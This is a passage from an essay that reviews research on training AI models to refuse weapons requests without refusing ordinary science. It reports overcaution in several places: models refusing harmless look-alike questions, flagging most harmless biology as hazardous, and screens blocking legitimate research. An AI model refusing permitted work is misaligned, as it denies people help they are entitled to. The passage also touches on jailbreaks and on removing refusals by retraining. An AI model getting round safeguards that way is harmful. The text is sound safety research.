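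Models that refused more threats also tended to refuse more of everything else, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rates. This suggests that both kinds of refusal depend on surface wording. More examples of blatant requests are unlikely to fix that problem.

### Writing the requests

A test needs specific requests, because those get past a model that has learned only to react to alarming words. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues vary the tone, length and level of detail of their requests, and some never name a pathogen. Training examples can be less specific. A request for help making a chemical weapon, with no substance or method named, shows the model what to decline without giving readers useful information.

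However, general examples may teach the model to recognise only general requests. How detailed the examples should be depends on whether the model's training data was filtered. A model trained on unfiltered data probably already has the knowledge that a detailed request would reveal, so the main risk is that the dataset leaks, and the developer can keep it private. If the data was filtered, detailed requests also teach the model some of what the filter removed, so the developer has more reason to keep the examples general.

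Weidener and colleagues show a way to write requests that are specific but contain no secret information. They filled a fixed set of task descriptions with protein names from public databases, then checked that the risky requests couldn't be identified by length or vocabulary. This method is better suited to measuring consistency than to defining harm. A protein designed to bind to a toxin could lead to a treatment, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse to design one.

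### Short refusals and explained ones

The wording of refusals in the training data affects how often a model refuses harmless questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the standard opening, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", from the explanation that often follows. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, changing only the wording of the refusals. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the share of requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered, with two test sets in each column.

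| How the training refusals were written | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal, then explanation | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Standard refusal alone | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Explanation, then standard refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Explanation alone | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Explanation alone, naming the act requested | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

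Repetition seems to be part of the cause. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the model answered far fewer harmless requests than with the explanation alone, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Writing the refusal in 15 different styles helped, but not as much as removing the refusal.

They also added the standard refusal only to examples containing one chosen word, such as "drug" or "shoot". The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the rate dropped from 88% to 72%. There were only 50 questions per word, so the smaller drops could be noise. Weapons data could cause the same problem. If every training example that mentions a virus opens with the same apology, the model may learn to refuse harmless questions about viruses.

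Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable across these conditions, and on tests with jailbreaks, models trained on explanations alone did as well as those trained on both parts. On plain harmful requests, though, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answered 1% and 0% after training on the standard format, and 6% and 8% after training on the most specific explanations. That increase is reasonable if the model also stops refusing harmless questions about balloons. It is harder to accept for weapons, where one detailed answer could matter, so a developer might keep a clear refusal after the explanation in the weapons examples.

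An explanation for a refusal can also reveal too much. "This would help someone spread a disease" is harmless, but explaining which step makes a procedure dangerous teaches the procedure. In the invented world of drugs that Li, Tang and colleagues built, warnings didn't keep the forbidden facts secret. Explanations for refusing weapons requests should therefore name the act and its consequences, and leave out the mechanism. A filtered model may struggle to do even this for new requests, since it can't explain what is wrong with a request it doesn't understand.

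### Partial answers

OpenAI has moved away from training its models to either answer a request or refuse it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe two users asking OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic device. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. The paper argues that training should focus on the model's reply rather than the user's apparent intent.

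In their method, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous question earns nothing, however helpful it is, because its safety score is 0. A curt refusal is safe but earns little because it doesn't help. A general answer can do well on both.

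Yuan and colleagues tested this on 620 biology prompts, including some that only sounded dangerous. When only the safety training differed, the new method was as safe as refusal training and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among the unsafe replies from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, 14.7% posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The controlled experiment is better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, though a model graded the replies in both comparisons.

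Partial answers suit the broad middle ground of dual-use biology. They work poorly for the narrow top tier defined by Marshall and colleagues, where even a general answer could help someone make a weapon and misjudging how much detail is safe could have serious consequences. The model must also know the subject well enough to leave out the right parts, so a filtered model would have little to offer beyond a refusal.

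### Adding harmless questions

Training models to refuse weapons questions is likely to make them refuse ordinary science questions too, unless something counteracts it. DeLeeuw found two small models that flagged 83% to 87% of harmless biology as hazardous. Some models refused questions about illegal but non-toxic drugs more often than questions about dangerous biology, as if they had learned to react to a topic's notoriety.

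The usual remedy for refusing harmless requests is to train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with proper answers. This works less well than one might expect. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, then repeated the training with these harmless look-alikes added. Averaged over the four test sets that did not overlap with the added examples, one model went from answering 72% of harmless requests to 78%, and the other two did not change.

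They got better results by training the models to tell the two kinds of prompt apart before any refusal training. This step made each model's internal activity less similar between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes. The three models then answered between 88% and 92% of the harmless requests on the same four test sets, and each stayed about as safe or became safer. The models lost a little factual knowledge, at most six points on any of the knowledge tests.

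Many of these look-alikes, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, share only words with the harmful requests. A harmless question about vaccines shares subject matter with a dangerous one about viruses, so the two should be harder to tell apart. It would make sense to write the weapons examples in pairs, as FORTRESS does, with the harmless half drawn from questions that students and doctors ask. BioTIER has 144 requests that a model should answer, including some of this kind, which Marshall and colleagues call "close-to-boundary".

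A pair is only useful if the developer scores both halves. To do this, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of risky requests refused + share of harmless requests answered − 1

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or answers everything, and 1 if it perfectly separates risky requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without detecting more of the risky requests. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), which asks models about harmless and controlled molecules, similarly takes a geometric mean, so a model that scores zero on either kind of molecule scores zero overall.

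### Where in training to put them

Experiments with general harms have had mixed results on whether refusals last longer when a model learns them during pretraining. Teaching weapons refusals in post-training has some practical advantages. The developer can train only on the replies, keep the examples private, and change them when testers find a gap, without pretraining a new model.

The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used to filter pretraining data would catch many detailed refusal dialogues along with the papers. To keep those dialogues, the developer would have to exempt them, which would let hazardous vocabulary back in. General dialogues that mention weapons only by category would mostly pass, and they would be the best candidates for pretraining if further research shows that refusals learned this early are much harder to remove.

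### Four policies compared

A developer can train a model to refuse, remove the knowledge, do both or do neither. How much protection each option gives depends on who holds the model's parameters. A company that serves its model through an interface can add screening to any of these options.

| Policy | Model served through an interface | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | Stops most casual requests, and the company can revise it quickly. A successful jailbreak reaches everything the model knows. | Stops casual requests until someone trains the refusals away, which takes little effort. |
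| Removal only | Limits what a jailbreak or theft yields. The model still explains supplied text and may invent answers. | Slows down anyone who lacks good training data. The model still explains supplied text. |
| Both | Covers stored knowledge and, less reliably, supplied text. Costs the most to build. | Removal still gives some protection after the refusals have gone. Supplied text remains a gap. |
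| Neither, with screening alone | Easy to update, but nothing stands behind a missed conversation. | No protection, because users can run the model without the screen. |

Refusal rates for served models understate the role of screening. In most of the setups in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, more refusals came from the company's interface than from the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the strict refusals they got from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason, which they read as a sign of a few fixed templates. A company could conclude that it doesn't need any refusal training for weapons.

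Relying on screening alone would be a mistake, because the screens seem to respond to surface wording and block a lot of legitimate research. A company with no other safeguard would have to set its screen strictly enough to catch everything. Refusal training lets the company loosen the screen a little, since the model can turn down some of what the screen misses.

Removal adds a different kind of protection. O'Brien and colleagues point out that several researchers treat resistance to tampering as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. A company with only refusals and screening has to argue that its safeguards will hold. If it has also removed the knowledge, it can argue that even if they failed, the model would be of limited use from memory. But Jerry Wei's account of Anthropic's experience suggests that narrow filtering achieves little and broad filtering has large drawbacks. For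 a served model, starting with refusals and screening therefore seems sensible, with the top tier filtered out the next time the company pretrains.

For an open-weight model, the best policy is to use both removal and refusals, and adding refusals takes little extra work once the developer has a filter. Refusals can stop casual misuse, including requests to explain a hazardous document, but the developer shouldn't count on them when estimating what a determined user could do. If the developer can use only one method, removal is the better choice because it withstands retraining for longer. If the developer publishes its refusal data along with the model, it should release the general requests and withhold the detailed ones, since people who train the refusals away can also read the dataset.
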